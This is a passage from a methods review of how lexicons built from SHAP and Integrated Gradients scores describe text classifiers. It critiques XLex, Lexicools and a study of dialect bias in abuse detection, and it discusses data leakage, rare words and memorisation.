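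Geng and colleagues tested only existing explanation methods, and only on sentiment and emotion in English texts. Word lists suit sentiment because many single words express it clearly, so they would presumably lose more on a task that depends more on how words combine. Researchers can check how much this matters for a given dataset by including a classifier that only counts words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) includes such a check for SST-2, the film-review collection in Geng and colleagues' tests. This tests whether the reviews are so simple that accounting for joint effects would add nothing to the explanations.

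No one seems to have directly replicated the comparison, but related work has moved beyond English. Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Styles across Languages*, trained versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, to rate the politeness of 22,800 messages between Wikipedia editors in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. They averaged Shapley values over whole categories of words, such as apologies and expressions of gratitude, both of which raised the politeness score in all four languages. Words like "bro" and "mate" lowered it in English but raised it in Japanese.

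A category average draws on many more occurrences than a single word's average, so it contains less random error. It also discards more information, because every word in the category shares one score. For Spanish and Japanese, Havaldar and colleagues first removed words whose link to politeness did not match the rest of their category, which makes the remaining categories look more uniform than they are in ordinary usage. They note that language models far outperform lexicons as classifiers, and they use the categories only to compare languages. They built no lexicons from simpler models, so it is unknown whether the SVM's lexicon would be competitive with RoBERTa's outside English.

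## Financial news and online sexism: lexicons used in place of the model

Geng and colleagues used lexicons as classifiers to measure what a word list loses compared with the model. Other researchers build lexicons from Shapley values to use in place of the model, because a list is small and fast, and anyone can look up why it gave a certain answer. XLex builds such a list for financial news, and Lexicools builds one for sexist posts on social media.

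### How XLex scores words

Researchers who study financial texts often use the Loughran-McDonald dictionary, a list of positive and negative words that experts compiled by hand. General word lists misjudge financial language. For example, "liability" usually sounds negative but is neutral in finance. In *Sentiment Analysis in Finance*, Rizinski, Peshov and colleagues (2024) built XLex to extend the Loughran-McDonald dictionary without more manual work.

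The researchers first trained RoBERTa to label financial sentences as positive or negative, using 1,748 examples. They then used SHAP to explain the model's predictions for other sentences, including one set of 9,202 about companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange and another of 6,086 that people had labelled neutral. Neutral sentences can be used because SHAP explains the model's output without needing a correct label, and a model with only two classes classifies every sentence as positive or negative.

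Each occurrence of a word goes on a positive or a negative list, depending on the sign of its SHAP score. The program then deletes entries of one or two letters, entries missing from an English dictionary, and words such as adverbs, prepositions and pronouns. It also merges the forms of a word, so "acquire", "acquired" and "acquiring" become one entry with 18 positive occurrences and a mean score of 0.30.

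These filters are crude. The length rule deletes "up" and "no", which presumably matter when a model processes text about profits. But the filters keep "amp", which occurs 568 times and is probably a remnant of "&amp;amp;", the web code for an ampersand.

Most common words are on both lists. XLex assigns such a word to the list where its scores have the larger sum, but keeps both means. Let $a^+$ be the mean size of the word's positive scores and $a^-$ the mean size of its negative ones. With the weights that Rizinski and colleagues chose, the word's final score is

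$$s(w)=\begin{cases}0.3\,a^+-0.1\,a^- & \text{if the word is assigned to the positive list,}\\ 0.1\,a^+-0.3\,a^- & \text{if it is assigned to the negative list.}\end{cases}$$

A sentence is positive if its words' scores sum to more than zero and negative if they sum to less.

This score can differ greatly from a signed mean, as three entries from the published lexicon show.

| Word | Positive occurrences (mean) | Negative occurrences (mean) | Signed mean | XLex score |
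|---|---|---|---|---|
| "new" | 426 (0.091) | 151 (0.021) | 0.061 | 0.025 |
| "china" | 213 (0.042) | 213 (0.033) | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| "amp" | 257 (0.038) | 311 (0.032) | −0.001 | −0.006 |

By signed mean, "new" is about 13 times as positive as "china", but by XLex score it is less than three times as positive. Once XLex has assigned a word to a list, its score doesn't reflect how often each sign occurred, and the opposite sign gets only a third of the weight. Words that push the model about equally in both directions therefore look more one-sided than they are.

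The last step merges XLex with the Loughran-McDonald dictionary. Each dictionary word adds or subtracts 0.1, four times the score of "new". "Abet" had a SHAP score of 0.025 from a single occurrence, but the dictionary lists it as negative, so its combined score is −0.09. For this word, the merged score reflects the experts' judgment rather than RoBERTa's use of the word.

### Accuracy, speed and size

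Rizinski and colleagues tested the lists on four sets of positive and negative sentences. The table gives the share of correct answers for a version of the Nasdaq lexicon, built from the Nasdaq sentences, in which each score is rescaled by the largest one. The "always positive" column gives the share of positive sentences in each set, which is the score a program would get by always answering "positive".

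| Test set | Sentences | Loughran-McDonald | XLex | Both combined | Always "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 885 | 0.303 | 0.836 | 0.843 | 0.875 |
| FiQA | 201 | 0.313 | 0.721 | 0.731 | 0.692 |
| PhraseBank and FiQA | 1,542 | 0.296 | 0.761 | 0.776 | 0.802 |
| SemEval headlines | 353 | 0.275 | 0.745 | 0.765 | 0.765 |

Most of XLex's apparent wide lead over the manual dictionary comes from coverage. The dictionary gave no answer for about 60% of the sentences, and the researchers counted these as errors. On the sentences it could answer, its accuracy averaged 0.766 across the experiments, compared with 0.744 for XLex and 0.793 for the two combined.

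Two of the researchers' examples show the trade-off. In a sentence about a company buying a business "for an undisclosed sum", the only word in the dictionary was "undisclosed", which it lists as negative, while XLex used the other words and was right. In a sentence about an airline starting "temporary layoffs", the dictionary was right because of "layoffs", but XLex added up the scores of more words and was wrong.

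Always answering "positive" is at least as accurate as the combined list on three of the four sets (last column), so accuracy alone is a poor measure of the list here. The list is still informative, because on Financial PhraseBank it found 72% of the negative sentences and 86% of the positive ones, while always answering "positive" finds no negative sentences. But only 43% of the sentences the list labeled negative were actually negative.

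Rizinski and colleagues give no accuracy for RoBERTa on these four sets. They cite 94% from an earlier survey, which used different test data, so the loss in accuracy from replacing the model with the list is unknown. On an ordinary processor, XLex classified 1,542 sentences in about 11 seconds, while RoBERTa took 16 minutes. The lexicon takes up 363 kilobytes and the model 1.32 gigabytes. However, a graphics processor makes RoBERTa about 26 times faster, and explaining the Nasdaq sentences took 23 hours on such a processor, though this has to be done only once.

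### Lexicools and the categories of sexism

Lexicools was an entry in a competition that Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) describe in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*. The organisers collected 20,000 posts from the social media platforms Reddit and Gab, and trained annotators labelled them. Task A was to decide whether a post is sexist. Task B was to assign each sexist post to one of four categories (threats, derogation, animosity and prejudiced discussion), and Task C was to assign it to one of eleven narrower ones.

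Nakwijit, Samir and Purver (2023), in *Lexicools at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, built a word list for each category in two ways. One used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how common a category $c$ is among posts containing the word $w$ with how common it is overall:

$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log_2\frac{P(c\mid w)}{P(c)}.$$

PMI needs labelled posts but no model, and it favours rare words. Threats make up 9% of the sexist training posts, so a word that occurs once, in a threat, gets a PMI of about 3.5, the highest possible value. A word that occurs in 100 posts, 60 of them threats, gets 2.7, although the evidence linking it to threats is far better. The PMI lists included "iceberg", "Australia" and "senate".

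For the other lists, the researchers trained BERT on Task A and explained its predictions with SHAP. They added up the scores of each word's pieces, then averaged the word's scores over the training posts. They kept words above the 90th percentile for Task B and above the 50th for Task C.

This BERT model only classified posts as sexist or not, so the categories must have come from the human labels. A high score on the threats list means that the word pushed BERT's prediction towards "sexist", but it doesn't show whether the word distinguishes threats from derogation. One common insult was among the ten highest-scoring words for all four categories in the final lists.

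The first lists covered too few words, so Nakwijit and colleagues extended them in three ways. They took words from unlabelled Gab posts, used the language model GPT-J to generate new sexist posts, and blanked out listed words in the training posts and used BERTweet, a model trained on tweets, to fill the gaps. The words from BERTweet worked best. Those from GPT-J made the Task B results worse, although BERT had already been used to filter out more than 70% of GPT-J's sentences as not sexist.

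To classify a post, the program adds up the scores of its words on each category's list and picks the category with the highest total. The table shows macro F1 on the researchers' own test texts.

| Classifier | Four categories | Eleven categories |
|---|---|---|
| PMI lists | 0.308 | 0.178 |
| Shapley lists | 0.271 | 0.120 |
| PMI lists with BERTweet's words | 0.369 | 0.212 |
| Shapley lists with BERTweet's words | 0.449 | 0.316 |
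| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.397 | 0.250 |
| BERT trained on the categories | 0.568 | 0.272 |

The first two rows are not comparable, because the researchers left out posts without any listed word. That removed up to 49.4% of posts for PMI but only 11.5% for the Shapley lists. After the extension, the Shapley lists did clearly better than the PMI lists and beat BERT on the eleven categories. Nakwijit and colleagues suggest that BERT uses only surface information when it has few examples per category. But their BERT may have been weak, since the best competition entry reached 0.561 on the same eleven categories.

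On the organisers' test set, whose labels competitors could not see, Lexicools scored 53.34% for Task B and 27.31% for Task C. Both scores were in the bottom quarter of the final ranking and below the 55.31% and 29.35% that Kirk and colleagues got from DistilBERT without additional training data. The Lexicools paper does not specify whether its scores came from the word lists, from logistic regression on the listed words, or from a BERT model that received the lists as extra input. The scores are closer to the BERT results in the researchers' own tests than to the word-list results, so they probably do not measure how well the lists work alone.

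### Keeping the grading texts separate

A lexicon gets an unfair advantage if researchers score its words on a test set and then grade it on the same texts. Suppose a word occurs once in each of $n$ texts, one of which is $x$. Its signed mean is

$$m(w)=\frac1n\,\phi_w(x)+\frac{n-1}{n}\,m_{-x}(w),$$

where $\phi_w(x)$ is its Shapley value in $x$ and $m_{-x}(w)$ is its mean over the other texts. When the lexicon classifies $x$, the first term feeds part of the model's own verdict on $x$ back into the answer. If a word occurs in no other text, this term is its whole score. In the extreme case where every word of $x$ is unique to it, local accuracy makes the scores sum exactly to the model's output minus the baseline. The lexicon then appears to classify as well as the model, but it has no scores for the words of a new text.

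The leak passes on the model's predictions, so it helps most when the model is accurate. The leak is worse with PMI, because PMI scores come directly from the correct labels.

To avoid this, researchers need separate texts for scoring the words, choosing settings such as cutoffs and weights, and the final evaluation. The model should not have been trained on the evaluation texts either. The two systems followed this rule to different degrees.

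| Purpose | XLex | Lexicools, own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training the explained model | 1,748 financial sentences | All labelled posts |
| Scoring the words | Nasdaq sentences or one of two other sets | Training part |
| Choosing the settings | The four test sets | Validation part |
| Grading the lexicon | The same four test sets | Test part |

Rizinski and colleagues kept the sentences that supplied the SHAP scores out of the test sets, and did not train RoBERTa on either. But they chose the weights 0.3 and 0.1 by trying 125 combinations on the test sets and keeping the one with the best average results. The reported accuracies are therefore biased upward, though probably not by much, because they used one combination for all the lexicons and test sets. One of the four test sets also combines sentences from Financial PhraseBank and FiQA, so the four results are not independent.

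Nakwijit and colleagues built their lists only from the training part, repeated the split five times and averaged the results. However, the BERT model used for the SHAP scores had already been trained on the posts in the test part. The effect on the results is probably small, because BERT learned only that these posts were sexist, which is true of every post in Tasks B and C. The blind test avoids this problem.

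### What good accuracy proves

A clean split makes the accuracy credible, but as with Geng and colleagues' lexicons, accuracy doesn't measure how faithful a lexicon is to a model. The Loughran-McDonald dictionary, which doesn't describe any model, was right on 77% of the sentences it could classify.

XLex shows that SHAP scores from RoBERTa contain useful information about financial sentiment, and that a large vocabulary helps. But RoBERTa may also depend on word order and on the words that the filters deleted, which the lexicon does not capture. Lexicools describes its model even less well, because it predicts categories that the BERT model it explains never distinguished, and much of its success depends on words that BERTweet supplied.

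Changing the text and checking whether the model's prediction changes gives better evidence. Nakwijit and colleagues added or removed negations in more than 100 training posts and found that BERT's classification rarely changed. A list that ignores negation would therefore misrepresent this model less than one that treats "not good" and "good" differently. They also added laughter such as "hahaha" to the beginning and end of 4,000 posts, which changed BERT's classification of 185 (4.6%). The presence of "hahaha" on the Shapley list for threats therefore doesn't mean that it usually decides the prediction.

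### Adding financial knowledge to the explanation

Merging a lexicon with an expert dictionary adds financial knowledge after the explanation is finished. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, use such knowledge earlier, to choose which phrases to score and what to replace them with. They don't build a lexicon, but their choices would affect any lexicon built from such scores.

One of Chen and Guo's examples uses FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial texts, which rates a sentence from −1 to 1. They score "strong", "earnings" and "for this quarter" against a neutral sentence about a "financial statement" for "this year". "Strong" gets 0.95 and "earnings" only 0.05. When "stable" replaces "strong", "stable" gets 0.57 and "earnings" rises to 0.34. They point out that "stable" is vague unless the reader knows what is stable. An average for "earnings" would hide how its score depends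 on the other words in the sentence.

They also prove that these scores follow several rules that a financial expert would expect. Under one rule, "strong" must not get a negative score if replacing the neutral wording with "strong" never lowers the model's output, whatever the rest of the sentence. This follows from the Shapley formula, because an average of changes that are all zero or positive cannot be negative. The rule applies only if the model behaves this way, and it does not guarantee that the model treats "strong" as good news.

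In another example, BART-Large-MNLI, a language model from Meta, classified a description of the hedge fund Voleon as 64% technology and 14% finance. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" added 0.50 to the technology score, while "quantitative investment management" added only 0.11 to the finance score. Chen and Guo conclude that the model responds too weakly to financial terms. The explanation should contradict financial knowledge here, because adjusting it to match expert opinion would have hidden the model's error.

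Choosing phrases and neutral wording changes what the scores measure, but the model still produces them. Putting financial knowledge into a model's instructions changes the behaviour being studied. Chen and Guo asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to rate the risks in company reports from 0 to 10. Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report received a total of 10, of which credit risks accounted for 4.04, market and liquidity risks for 2.75, and general risk factors for only 0.22. The researchers take the last figure as a sign that the model recognised vague statements, but it partly reflects their instruction to give highly generic statements a score of 0.

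The bank collapsed in March 2023, and Chen and Guo consider its high score consistent with that. But GPT-5.2 was released years later, so its training data may have covered the collapse. It also gave a 10 to Wells Fargo, which had not failed.

Chen and Guo's way of obtaining the scores further weakens the link to the model. For the banks, GPT-5.2 read the whole report and then scored every combination of its sections in one reply, giving 64 scores for a six-section report. These scores are the model's estimates of how it would rate partial reports, and they may differ from the ratings it would give if it saw only those sections. When Chen and Guo compared two annual reports from the shoe company Crocs, the model decided which report was riskier and then gave every combination a score with the same sign. They therefore made a separate request for each combination of the Crocs reports, but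 kept the single reply for the banks.

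## Abusive-language detection: a known dialect bias that the word lists did not show

Another way to test a lexicon is to check whether the averaged scores reveal a known fault that the model probably has. Marchiori Manerba and Morini (2022) tried this with a classifier for abusive tweets in *Exposing Racial Dialect Bias in Abusive Language Detection*. They looked for a tendency to flag harmless tweets in African-American English, a dialect used by many African Americans, though not all, and by some other people.

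### The tweets and their labels

The tweets came from a public collection of about 100,000, which crowdworkers had labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Two earlier studies had found that classifiers trained on this collection are biased against African-American English. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a small neural network that wrongly labelled 26.0% of tweets in African-American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of tweets in white-aligned English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a logistic regression that, when applied to new tweets, labelled 28.9% of those by users of African-American English as hateful or abusive, compared with 14.1% of those by users of white-aligned English.

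Part of the bias comes from the labels. Sap and colleagues asked new workers whether tweets in African-American English could offend anyone, on a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). The average rating fell from 0.55 to 0.44 when the instructions named the likely dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of such evidence, cites a finding that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic.

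Marchiori Manerba and Morini dropped the spam and merged the hateful and abusive tweets into one class, which left 49,430 non-abusive tweets and 23,764 abusive ones. They trained BERT on about 59,000 tweets and tested it on about 15,000. It reached a weighted F1 of 93.6%, which is the average of the two classes' F1 scores weighted by class size.

### What the averages showed

The researchers used Integrated Gradients to explain the classifier's prediction for every test tweet. They then averaged each word's scores separately for tweets classified as abusive and tweets classified as non-abusive. SHAP would have taken too long for 15,000 tweets, so the lists for the whole test set contain no Shapley values.

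The top words for the abusive class were mostly insults and swear words, but the list also had neutral words such as "streets", "clown" and "pigs", and names of groups, including "gay", "lesbian" and "jew". According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, research from 2018 had already shown that group names can become false signals of toxicity when too many of the abusive training examples contain them. The lexicon therefore gave a clue to this known bias, which is tied to particular words, but words typical of African-American English did not stand out.

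The top two words on the non-abusive list were "portrait" and "creativity". The third was a sexist insult that was also among the top words for the abusive class. "Passport", "christmas" and "excitedly" were also prominent on the non-abusive list.

To look more closely at the dialect, Marchiori Manerba and Morini used a program that estimates how likely a tweet is to be in African-American English. Its developers suggest trusting estimates of 80% or higher. The researchers lowered the threshold to 70% but still found only 74 such tweets in the test set, 65 of them labelled abusive. The new Integrated Gradients lists included another sexist slang term for the non-abusive class, and "em" and "gotta" among the lower-scoring words for the abusive class. SHAP, which they ran only on these 74 tweets, gave the highest averages to common swear words and insults. The researchers concluded that explanation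 methods alone could not effectively uncover the bias.

### An insult on both lists

Marchiori Manerba and Morini give two possible reasons why the insult ranks third on the non-abusive list. The word may have received its high scores in abusive tweets that the classifier mistook for harmless ones. Or the scores may reflect friendly use of the word in African-American English.

The first explanation is incomplete. If the insult had pushed a prediction towards "abusive" and the classifier had still missed the abuse, the word's score for the non-abusive class would be negative. A high positive score means that, according to Integrated Gradients, the word itself pushed predictions towards "non-abusive" in those tweets. The second explanation would fit a positive score, but it would be evidence against the expected bias, because a classifier that recognises the friendly use is treating the dialect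 correctly.

The high rank may also rest on very few tweets. Davidson and colleagues' classifier labelled more than 99% of the tweets with this insult as hateful or abusive, in both groups of users. If BERT behaves similarly, the non-abusive group contains only a handful of tweets with the insult. Grouping by predicted class also tends to select tweets in which a word happened to score towards that class, as in the example with log-odds of 1 and −1. The study reports neither a count for the word nor a minimum number of occurrences. Printing the non-abusive tweets that contain the insult, with its score in each, would probably show within minutes why the word ranks so high.

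### Rare words and small groups

A test set can only supply scores for the words it contains. If a share $q$ of all texts contain a word, the chance that it occurs in at least one of $n$ randomly chosen texts is

$$P=1-(1-q)^n.$$

The table applies this to a word found in one text in 10,000. The last column matters if the lexicon has a cutoff of three texts.

| Texts in the explanation set | Expected texts with the word | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
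|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 15,000 | 1.5 | 78% | 19% |
| 100,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

Even with 15,000 texts, the word has about a 20% chance of being missing altogether and an 80% chance of falling below the cutoff. Its absence from the list is therefore almost no evidence of how the model treats it.

The same formula applies within a group of texts. A word that occurs in 1% of dialect tweets has a 52% chance of appearing among 74 of them, but only a 9% chance of appearing among the nine that were labelled non-abusive. Those nine matter for this bias because only non-abusive tweets can be wrongly flagged as abusive.

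When a word occurs in both dialects, its average can hide a large difference between them. Suppose a swear word occurs 500 times in the test set, five of them in dialect tweets. Its Shapley value is 0.6 in those five and 0.2 everywhere else, so it adds three times as much to the abuse score in the dialect. Its average is 0.204, compared with 0.200 without the dialect tweets. A larger test set would not help, because the dialect's share of the occurrences would stay the same.

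Other collections have the same shortage of harmless dialect texts. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) reports 6,205 texts in African-American English in a dataset of 134,457. Of these 6,205 texts, 94% are labeled toxic, which leaves only about 370 harmless examples of the dialect. By comparison, 36% of the standard English texts are labeled toxic.

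### When the biased words look right

The lists may also have seemed uninformative because the researchers expected the bias to appear as dialect words with high scores. It may instead work through ordinary swear words, which belong near the top of any list for abusive language.

Suppose a classifier flags every tweet with a certain swear word and nothing else. If the word occurs in 6% of harmless tweets in one dialect and 2% in another, the classifier wrongly flags harmless tweets in the first dialect three times as often. The word gets the same high score in every tweet that contains it, so its average score is accurate. But the word list doesn't show the unequal treatment, because it contains no information about who uses the word or how often they mean it as abuse.

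Davidson and colleagues found something close to this for two words. The sexist insult occurred in about 1.7% of tweets by users of African-American English and 0.5% of tweets by users of white-aligned English. A reclaimed form of a racial slur, which African Americans typically use without hostility, occurred in 2.25% and 0.15%, respectively. When hateful and abusive tweets are counted together, as in the BERT study, the classifier flagged almost every tweet containing either word, regardless of which group wrote it. These words affected the groups differently mainly because one group used them more.

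But the two words account for less than a quarter of the overall gap of 15 percentage points, even if no tweet contained both. The rest must come from other words or from features that no single word captures. Sap and colleagues found that almost none of the correlations between the labels and the dialect depended on a single word either. They measured the correlations for "abusive" and "hateful", then, for each word in the vocabulary, measured them again without the tweets containing that word. The exception was the correlation with "hateful", which dropped from 0.141 to 0.047 without the tweets containing the reclaimed slur. Removing those tweets slightly raised the correlation with "abusive", from 0.355 to 0.376.

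Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*, directly tested how swear words affect a model's labels. They trained BERT on part of the same collection and applied it to about 6,000 tweets in African-American English that contained swear words. When they replaced the swear words with milder words of similar meaning, the share of tweets that BERT labelled hateful fell from 27.9% to 5.5%, and the share it labelled abusive fell from 67.8% to 51.0%.

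Swear words clearly had a large effect, but BERT still flagged more than half of the edited tweets. Imperfect editing explains some of this, since only 78% of 50 tweets checked by hand had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Some of the tweets may also have been abusive in any wording. Harris and colleagues then looked at four grammatical features, such as "finna" for "about to" and "he be" for habits, and found that tweets with them got roughly the same labels as other dialect tweets. They leave open whether combinations of features matter. They also didn't edit tweets in white-aligned English for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between the dialects comes from swearing.

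A lexicon can show this kind of bias if it also lists how strongly each word is associated with a dialect. Sap and colleagues trained simple classifiers with a fixed weight for each word and plotted the weights against each word's association with African-American English. The two words with the highest weights for "hateful" were forms of the reclaimed slur, and both were strongly associated with the dialect. The same plot would work for averaged attribution scores. It would identify words worth testing but miss bias that arises from combinations of words.

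### What the study can rule out

Marchiori Manerba and Morini blame the small number of dialect tweets and the limits of explanation methods, many of which were designed for tabular data. They also describe the bias as highly implicit, which the evidence on swear words and labels partly supports. Their classifier may also have been less biased than they assumed.

They define a biased classifier as one that wrongly flags tweets in African-American English more often than tweets in white-aligned English. However, they never report those two rates, relying instead on earlier findings about the dataset, which came from other models. Changing the model, dropping spam and merging two classes could all change the size of the bias, although they are unlikely to remove it.

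The study contains some evidence of the expected bias, but too little to establish it. BERT wrongly flagged three of the nine non-abusive dialect tweets (33%), but with so few tweets the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 70%. The weighted F1 suggests that BERT wrongly flagged at most about 10% of all non-abusive test tweets. At that rate, three or more mistakes in nine tweets would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

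The true number of false flags may be higher. Of the 74 dialect tweets, 88% were labeled "abusive", compared with 32% of the whole collection. If crowdworkers misjudged some of these tweets and BERT learned to repeat their errors, its mistakes count as correct predictions. Error rates based on the same labels, including those that Sap and colleagues report, therefore show only the bias that a model adds to that of the annotators.

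The study also cannot show whether the explanation methods failed, because it has no deletion test and ran the two methods together only on dialect tweets. In one of the three wrongly flagged tweets, both methods gave weight to a slang term used without hostility, and SHAP also gave weight to most of "ain't". In two other dialect tweets, both gave weight to the reclaimed slur. Single explanations therefore did point to words connected with the dialect, although the averages over the whole test set did not. This makes it less likely that the methods were simply unable to detect the dialect.

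Tests run in a fixed order could help determine why the word lists showed no dialect bias. Measuring false flags on a few thousand harmless tweets in each dialect would show whether the classifier is biased at all. If it is, building new lists from explanations of those tweets would show whether the original test set had too few of them. If the new lists still didn't show the bias, researchers could replace suspicious words and rewrite whole sentences to see whether the bias depends on single words. They could also test the explanation methods on a classifier deliberately trained to penalise a chosen dialect word.

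### A separate lexicon for each group

A subgroup lexicon averages scores only over the texts of one group. Comparing two such lists can reveal words that the model treats differently in the two groups, like the swear word that scored 0.6 in one dialect and 0.2 in the other. For a study of false flags, both lists should cover only harmless texts, but the list for the 74 dialect tweets is based mostly on abusive ones.

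Such lists require many texts. If a word's Shapley values have a standard deviation of 0.3, the word must occur in 36 dialect tweets for its average to have a standard error of 0.05. For a word that occurs in 2% of dialect tweets, that means 1,800 dialect tweets. At the rate of 74 in 15,000, the researchers would need a test set of about 365,000 tweets, or three million if the 1,800 must also be labelled non-abusive. They suggest combining the results from several data splits, but even if every tweet in their collection were used in a test set, that would yield only about 360 dialect tweets.

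Collecting tweets by dialect from the start takes less work. *How AI Fails* (2025) filtered a public collection of about 59 million tweets to get 10,000 in African-American English and 10,000 in standard English, each with a probability above 80% of belonging to its dialect. These tweets have no labels for abuse. Computing explanations doesn't require labels, but somebody has to judge which tweets are harmless before a flag can count as a mistake.

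Dividing texts by dialect also introduces errors. The usual program recognises the dialect by its vocabulary, so the words it relies on are bound to be common in the resulting group. Davidson and colleagues warn that the program may rely on some of the same words that the abuse classifiers penalise, which would make the bias look larger than it is. Harris and colleagues add that some tweets may come from people imitating the dialect, often incorrectly. Lowering the threshold, as Marchiori Manerba and Morini did, brings in more tweets but also more misclassified ones.

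### Test texts written for the purpose

Researchers can also write pairs of texts with the same meaning and compare the model's outputs directly. Sap and colleagues give an example from Perspective, Alphabet's tool for scoring toxicity. At the time, it scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and an equivalent sentence in African-American English at 95%. The second sentence contained a mild swear word that did not make it any less friendly. This pair shows a problem that the word lists, based on 15,000 tweets, did not reveal.

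In 2021, FBK, an Italian research institute, announced similar work by Marta Marchiori Manerba and Sara Tonelli, who had written tests for bias in abuse classifiers with CheckList, a tool for checking a model's behavior on specially designed texts. Such tests take a long time to write, though they run quickly. Tests for a dialect must be written by people who speak it, and they cover only the expressions those people think of. They also don't show how often such expressions occur in real tweets, so a model may fail half of the tests and still make few mistakes in practice, or pass most of them and make many.

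Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, compared direct tests with attribution scores for a simpler kind of bias. They replaced words for one race, gender or religion with words for another and measured how much the model's probability changed. They then checked whether the original word's attribution score predicted this change, using 16 variants of explanation methods, including Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Several methods predicted the change well for single texts. The best were those that remove a word and record the effect, and those that use the size of the model's gradients. The paper does not name Kernel SHAP or Integrated Gradients among the best.

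The results were worse when Wang and colleagues used averages. They took the mean absolute score of the identity words over 200 or 500 validation texts and used it to rank differently trained versions of a model from least to most biased. No explanation method consistently ranked them as well as the average of the replacement tests on the same texts. The researchers suspect that training a model to be less biased also changes how its attribution scores behave, which makes the scores hard to compare between models. Explanations also often take more computing time than the replacement tests, so the researchers advise against using them to rank models by bias.

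Their tests concern words for groups rather than a dialect, which often has no single word to replace. But if researchers can describe a bias precisely enough to test for it, they should test for it directly. A lexicon is more useful for suggesting biases that nobody has thought of.

### When dialect is what the model predicts

Explanations can find dialect words under better conditions. In *Extracting Lexical Features from Dialects via Interpretable Dialect Classifiers*, Xie, Ahia and colleagues (2024) trained versions of XLM-RoBERTa to distinguish related varieties of a language, such as the Mandarin of mainland China and that of Taiwan. Their main method, leave-one-out, scores a word by how much the probability falls when only that word is removed. They did not use Shapley values. They kept the highest-scoring words from correct predictions, discarded any that were not unique to one variety,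 and ranked the rest by TF-IDF.

Three annotators then judged which variety of Mandarin each of the top 20 words for each variety belonged to. About 89% of their choices on each list were correct, compared with 70% and 60% for lists based on TF-IDF alone. For Sicilian and Italian, which share much of their vocabulary, a single annotator considered 45% of the Sicilian words and 63% of the Italian words distinctive.

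The Mandarin test set had only 955 sentences, compared with 15,000 tweets, but dialect was the class to be predicted. About half of the sentences belonged to each variety, the labels were reliable, and a distinctive word could decide the prediction by itself. The two varieties also use different forms of many characters. In the tweets, dialect was a hidden property of one text in 200, and nothing in the task required the classifier to separate it from abuse. The filter for unique words would also have removed the common swear words that may account for much of the bias.

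Even here, the explanations missed most occurrences of known dialect words. Xie and colleagues tested leave-one-out on 11 pairs of words that differ between the two varieties of Mandarin, such as the words for "pineapple" and "software". It selected the mainland words in 39% of their occurrences on average and the Taiwanese words in 33%. It never selected the mainland words for "platform" and "Sydney". The researchers found that the sentences usually contained other distinctive words. When several words support the same prediction, removing one hardly changes it, whereas Shapley values would give each word a share of the credit.

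Grammatical features were harder to detect. In Low Saxon, a group of dialects in Germany and the Netherlands, some dialects end plural verbs in "-et" and others in "-en". Explanations for the "-et" dialects selected words with that ending in only 1% of cases, perhaps because many words that are not plural verbs end the same way. A word list can easily miss a feature that is spread over many words, and this may also happen with the grammar of African-American English.

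### Looking at the wrongly flagged comments

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) looked directly at a classifier's mistakes. They trained RoBERTa on 20,000 comments from news websites and tested it on 4,000 others. It classified 94% of the test comments correctly, but more than a third of the comments it flagged as toxic were harmless. It correctly flagged 196 toxic comments, missed 120, and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones.

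The researchers used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to explain selected comments from each group. In wrongly flagged comments, SHAP sometimes assigned most of the credit to a single trigger, such as a swear word or political term. One example was a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton looking down on "us poor, deplorable masses". Integrated Gradients spread the credit over more words, which included more of the context but made the cause of the flag harder to see.

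Explanations of mistakes can therefore suggest a cause that an average over 4,000 comments might hide, since only 3% of the comments were wrongly flagged. But Dhara and Sheth chose individual cases in which the model was confident, and they don't report how many of the 118 wrongly flagged comments follow the pattern. They also didn't build an averaged lexicon or compare dialects. Explaining all 314 flagged comments wouldn't take much work, and comparing the averages for the 118 wrong flags with those for the 196 correct ones would show which triggers are typical of the mistakes.

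## Training texts or held-out texts: what each explanation set shows

Marchiori Manerba and Morini built their word lists from explanations of test tweets, Geng and colleagues used training texts, and Alexander and colleagues used a mix of the two. The choice matters because a model can behave differently on texts it was trained on than on new ones.

Many researchers explain only held-out data. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), for example, ranks molecular features by their mean absolute SHAP score over a held-out test set. Others have reasons to prefer the training data. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from tabular data and tree-based models, so not all of it applies to text.

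### What memorising does to a word's score

A model memorises a training example if it gets the example right only because it was trained on it. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, looked for such examples among the 6,920 film-review sentences they used to train DistilBERT. For each sentence, they estimated how much the model's probability for the correct label would fall if the sentence counted for less in training. The most memorised sentences were unusual for their class. In the most memorised tenth of negative sentences, 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% in all negative sentences. In the most memorised negative sentence, the reviewer first praises a film's "tremendous promise" and then compares the film to a sinking freighter.

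Memorising training sentences can affect a lexicon. Suppose a model adds 1 to its output for "tremendous" and nothing for "freighter". To get one training sentence containing both words right, it has also learned to subtract 4 whenever they occur together. The Shapley value splits the −4 equally, so in that sentence "tremendous" scores 1 − 2 = −1 and "freighter" scores −2. A lexicon built from the training texts therefore lists "freighter" as a strongly negative word. In a held-out review that contains "freighter" but not "tremendous", "freighter" scores 0.

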